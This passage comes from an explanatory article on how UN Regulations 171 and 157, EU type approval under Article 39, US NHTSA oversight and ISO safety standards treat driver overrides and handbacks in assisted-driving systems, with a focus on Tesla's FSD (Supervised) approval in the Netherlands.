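| Accelerates harder than the system | Stop controlling speed | Automatically, at the system's current maximum speed |
| Steers | Stop steering, though it may allow small corrections | No specific rule |

Braking counts as moderate if the car loses no more than 30 km/h (19 mph) in two seconds, an average of about 4.2 m/s². Under the 2024 text, the driver had to take a separate action after every braking override. The amendment is convenient for drivers who tap the brake, but it also allows more handbacks that the driver did not request.

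After an accelerator override, the system's maximum speed is the one the driver set or the speed limit the car has detected. If a driver lets go of the pedal at 70 mph on a 30 mph street, the system has to slow the car down. The override rules don't require it to check first whether the car can still get around the next corner.

The force needed to override the steering may not exceed 50 newtons. Applied at the rim of the steering wheel described earlier, 50 newtons produces a torque of 9 newton-meters, more than three times what a resting arm produces. A carmaker could therefore set the threshold too high for a resting arm to reach and still comply. But the override rules set no minimum force, so a system that switches off at a light touch also complies.

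If the driver steers during a maneuver such as a lane change, the system must abandon the maneuver unless the driver is steering the same way or making a small correction.

### When the software may keep steering

How long the software may steer during an accelerator override depends mostly on its "system boundaries", the measurable limits set by the manufacturer within which the system is designed to assist the driver. Under the 2024 text, a system that detects it has crossed a boundary must go into stand-by, where it no longer controls the car, and alert the driver immediately. The manufacturer must also list any boundaries the system can't detect and justify why it is safe without detecting them.

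In every car, the system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country. If a driver accelerates past that limit, the system has to withdraw in a way the driver can manage, for example by continuing to steer while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

This limit would not have helped on a street like the one in Katy. In a country with a national maximum of 130 km/h (81 mph), software could legally keep steering at 73 mph between houses unless the manufacturer had declared a lower boundary for residential streets. The regulation allows this because the designed speed range can take traffic and surroundings into account.

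Curves have a separate limit. The system must normally keep a car in its lane as long as this takes no more than 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, or less if the manufacturer specifies a lower limit. On a curve with a radius of 150 m, a car reaches 3 m/s² at 47 mph. If the driver presses the accelerator and takes the curve at 62 mph, the car needs 5.1 m/s², which the tires can provide on dry pavement but which exceeds the system's limit. If a front tire then starts to cross the lane marking and the driver is not steering, the system must keep helping as far as it can and warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration.

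The 01 series also allows hands-off driving on highways at up to 130 km/h. When the system detects a boundary on the road ahead in time, it must ask the driver to hold the wheel at least five seconds before the car reaches it. But if the car reaches a boundary because the driver accelerated, the request comes only when the car gets there.

In the same mode, the system may suppress the driver's acceleration to stay within its boundaries, but the driver must be able to cancel the suppression. A limiter like the one proposed after Katy would therefore be legal in that mode only if the driver could cancel it. It would stop many mistaken presses of the accelerator, but it would stop an unconscious driver's press only if canceling it required a new, deliberate action. Emergency braking is a separate system with its own rules, and Regulation 171 forbids the driver assistance system from switching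 it off.

The system must also show drivers whether it is active or in stand-by and warn them of its boundaries, using timely and unambiguous signals. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, drivers were about evenly split on whether they or the system steers after they press the accelerator, so a single "active" light would not be enough. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a separate light for each control.

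Another rule, relevant to Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, allows the system to go from off to on only after a deliberate action by the driver. An emergency maneuver might qualify as a separate safety function, but software that switches itself on "and then continue[s] driving" seems hard to reconcile with this rule.

### How an authority checks a system

The approval authority relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents, physical tests on a track and on public roads, and monitoring after the car goes on sale. The manufacturer must show through both the audit and the relevant tests that it meets the override rules.

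The wording of each rule indicates what kind of proof it needs. UNECE uses "shall" for things the system must always do, including in tests, and "shall aim to" where success may depend on circumstances. It uses "shall be designed to" for requirements that are hard to test directly, which the authority checks mainly by examining the design. The 01 series uses "shall be designed to" for keeping the car controllable when an override ends assistance.

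Examining the design works well for a written formula, because an engineer can read the code and see that steering torque fades over two seconds after the driver presses the accelerator. A learned policy has no such formula, so the authority would need to test the policy's behavior in the states that overrides produce.

Manufacturers must also report crashes that injure someone or set off the airbags if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. For systems that start maneuvers by themselves, this period is seven seconds. In 43 of the 55 accidental Autopilot overrides that NHTSA studied closely, the car crashed within five seconds of the override, so even the shorter period would cover most crashes of that kind.

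### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

The 01 series introduced maneuvers that the system starts by itself, as well as hands-off driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A supplement then set up a way for authorities to exchange incident data.

In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles sent a further version, the 02 series, to a vote in June. Norway's representative warned that the extra hands-off driving and system-initiated maneuvers might bring these systems too close to automated driving, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. China and Norway also asked whether anyone had studied the safety effects of earlier amendments before adding more. The head of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and wasn't meant to fix safety problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That reply fairly describes the process but doesn't say whether anyone had studied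 those effects.

A separate proposal from April 2026 would clarify the existing 01 series. It would allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a barrier between directions and no intersections, with a speed limit of 80 km/h or more. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also deals with the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms in tests. A small change in the camera image can change a learned policy's path, so passing a test once is weaker evidence for a learned policy than for a fixed formula. An amendment from May, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would specify that the system must leave active mode when it crosses a boundary, except while responding to an unresponsive driver.

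### When the system is the driver

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for highways. It describes the activated system as being "in primary control of the vehicle". The driver may look away but must take over when asked. The regulation's 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

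The driver can still override this system at any time, but the conditions differ because the driver may not have been watching the road.

| Question | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| How hard must the driver steer? | 50 newtons at most | Hard and long enough to rule out an accident, depending partly on whether the driver is attentive |
| What does the accelerator do? | Always overrides speed control | May override speed control, but must not make the system break the regulation's other rules |
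| What follows a pedal press? | The system may stay active | The system asks the driver to take over |
| Can the system resist the driver? | The driver has priority | Yes, if the driver's input is about to cause a collision |

Under Regulation 157 (last row), if the system detects that a collision is imminent because of what the driver is doing, it may reduce or suppress the driver's input on any control. The reasoning is that someone who has just looked up from a film may press the wrong pedal or swerve into traffic. This matches the critics' position in the Katy case.

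Giving the driver priority makes more sense at Level 2 than at Level 3, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road. But McGee, in Key Largo, was reaching for a phone while he was legally responsible for supervising his car, and his input was no better informed than that of a Level 3 driver who has just looked up. Level 2 cars already monitor the driver's attention, and carmakers could use that information to decide how much to trust a pedal press.

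Recent changes to Regulation 157 concern matters other than the driver's override. A supplement adopted in 2025 limits lane changes to roads where the car can assess the speed of approaching vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal that would give other countries' authorities 30 days to comment before an approval. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026.

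### The exemption for FSD (Supervised)

Normally, a car type approved in one EU country can be sold in all of them. Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 offers another route to approval for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict, describe the safety implications, and present test results showing that the car is at least as safe as the rules require.

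A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless others choose to accept it. The European Commission must authorize an EU-wide approval after a vote by member states. The vote passes if at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, support it. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

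The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026. Drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel if they remain attentive and responsible, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

Tesla sets out its case in a public dashboard, Tesla's *Article 39*. It argues that a neural network trained to imitate good human driving doesn't fit rules written for deterministic software, and asks for five exemptions:

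- starting maneuvers and omitting hands-on requests on highways
- doing the same on other roads
- starting maneuvers even if the car has just warned the driver about inattention
- cornering harder than 3 m/s²
- exceeding the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic

None of Tesla's exemption requests concerns the override rules, so FSD (Supervised) should have to meet those rules like any other system. But the exemptions change when overrides can happen. Regulation 171 allows hands-off driving only on highways, and it requires the warning about accelerating past a boundary in that mode. Tesla's requests don't make clear whether the same warning applies when a driver in a Dutch town presses the accelerator with both hands off the wheel.

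### What Tesla's evidence covers

The dashboard is the applicant's own evidence and lists eight studies, on mileage, warning signs such as emergency braking, lane changes, driver fatigue, collisions, test driving in Europe, fixed routes and speed. In North America, FSD (Supervised) had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may choose easier conditions for FSD.

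Tesla's engineering drivers covered more than 793,000 miles in Europe, and the company attributes no collisions in that distance to the software. At 95% confidence, the true rate of such collisions could be as high as about one per 264,000 miles. The result also reflects the drivers' training and their ability to step in. Only about 42,000 of the European miles in 2025 were on local access roads, where a van is most likely to block the lane.

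As Tesla's overview describes them, none of the eight studies is about what the car does during or after an override. In the road and track videos, FSD is active throughout "with no driver interventions". This is reasonable for showing that the software can drive, but it leaves out the moments when control passes between the software and the driver.

Overall collision rates can't fill that gap. If overrides and the seconds after them made up 1% of the miles and had five times the collision rate of the rest, they would raise the overall rate by only 4%, which would be too small to notice alongside a reduction of 40% or more.

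Tesla probably has the data it needs. In the fixed-route study, cars passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. If the test driver took over in some of those failures and then returned control, the recordings would show how the policy drove after a handback. Tesla could also count handbacks among its customers, who drove 82 million miles with FSD on North American local access roads in 2025.

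### The dispute over the Dutch approval

In June 2026, Reuters reported that independent researchers considered the safety figures Tesla had given to European regulators misleading. RDW denied that the data were misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) describes internal emails that show Tesla putting pressure on RDW during its review. This pressure is a reason for independent scrutiny, but it doesn't show that RDW's conclusion was wrong.

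Outsiders have had trouble providing that scrutiny because Tesla asked to keep the European safety file confidential (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The dashboard is public, but it is Tesla's own summary.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one national approval (*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, 2026). But Germany's transport minister supports a fast EU-wide approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's population, so its vote matters a great deal.

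Member states did not vote in October, partly because of concerns about speed (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*). In November, RDW approved a change that lets the software exceed speed limits by at most 10% instead of 50% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 50 km/h street, this lowers the highest speed from 75 to 55 km/h and the car's kinetic energy at that speed by 46%. The cap applies to speeds the software chooses, and a driver can still exceed it by pressing the accelerator. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the states may vote on December 15, 2026, on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

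### Oversight after the sale in the United States

No US authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, none of which sets conditions for overriding a Level 2 system. The closest is the standard for accelerator controls, which requires the engine or motor to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal. This standard addresses stuck pedals and does not cover whether the driver or the system steers while the pedal is down.

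NHTSA therefore acts mainly after problems appear. It can demand data, investigate, and order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the car meets every standard. It also requires companies to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, a much longer window than the UN's. Injured people can also sue, as in the Key Largo case.

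A safety investigation can take years to lead to a recall. The one that led to Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall began in August 2021, and even after the recall, NHTSA had to ask whether the remedy worked. Popa reports that a US congressman has now asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel.

The American approach has advantages too. Tesla can fix a bad override threshold in its customers' cars within days, while in Europe RDW had to approve even a reduction in speed. Most of the evidence Tesla submitted in Europe comes from North American roads, where customers could use the software without prior approval. However, bystanders in the United States are exposed to the risk while that evidence accumulates.

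### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Two voluntary engineering standards give a more detailed method than either legal system. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by severity (S0 to S3), by how often the car is in the relevant situation (E0 to E4), and by how well drivers can avoid harm (C0 to C3). C2 means that at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, and C3 means that fewer could. Together, the ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to the strictest, D.

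An override function could have ratings like these, which are only illustrative.

| Fault at highway speed | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ignores the driver's steering | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| A false torque reading switches steering off without a warning | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The same false reading, with a warning that most drivers react to in time | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |

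For level D, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Engineers might use two torque sensors and check that they agree. The warning lowers the level only if tests with real drivers show that it works, which is harder to show for hands-off driving.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, because the design is inadequate or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. The autopilot at Nagoya would fall into this category, as would a learned policy that has no broken parts but steers badly from a grass verge. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are situations that expose such weaknesses. They then change the function or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for hazardous situations nobody has thought of yet.

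A driver hurrying the car through a stop sign and a handback on a sidewalk are both foreseeable triggering conditions for an override function. A carmaker that follows the standard and has identified these conditions can't dismiss them as the driver's fault.

### A safety argument for the sidewalk detour

A safety argument divides the claim that something is safe into steps and gives evidence for each. One case is a driver who steers around a delivery van at about 5 mph, with two tires on the sidewalk, and then turns the software back on before the car is back in the lane.

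| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver can take over the steering at any moment | Force measurements and fault tests under ISO 26262 |
| 2 | The software does not work against the driver during the detour | Recorded steering and motor commands |
| 3 | The driver knows which controls the software has | Tests of the display with ordinary drivers |
| 4 | The software detects that the car is partly on the sidewalk | Detection tests at many curbs, in varied light and weather |
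| 5 | If it accepts control there, it returns to the lane without endangering anyone | **Missing for the learned policy** |
| 6 | If it refuses control, the driver understands and keeps driving | Tests with ordinary drivers |

Carmakers have established methods for every step except step 5. Regulation 171 has no specific rule for handback after a steering override. Its general conditions let the system activate if the driver is belted in and monitored, nothing has failed, and the system has not detected that it is outside its boundaries. If the carmaker hasn't declared the sidewalk a boundary, or the software fails to recognize the sidewalk, the car can meet these conditions with two tires over the curb.

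To support step 5, a carmaker would have to start the policy from many positions on sidewalks and observe what it does. To be 95% confident that fewer than one handback in 1,000 ends in a dangerous maneuver, the carmaker would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. The tests would have to include pedestrians who react to the car, which the simulators described earlier mostly lack. After each major retraining, the carmaker would have to repeat many of the tests because the policy may behave differently.

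A carmaker does not need step 5 if the software blocks every handback on a sidewalk. The argument then depends on step 4, which is easier to test because the software only has to classify where the car is. If drivers attempted 100,000 handbacks on sidewalks a year and the software failed to recognize the sidewalk in one of every 100 attempts, the policy would still start from a sidewalk 1,000 times a year.
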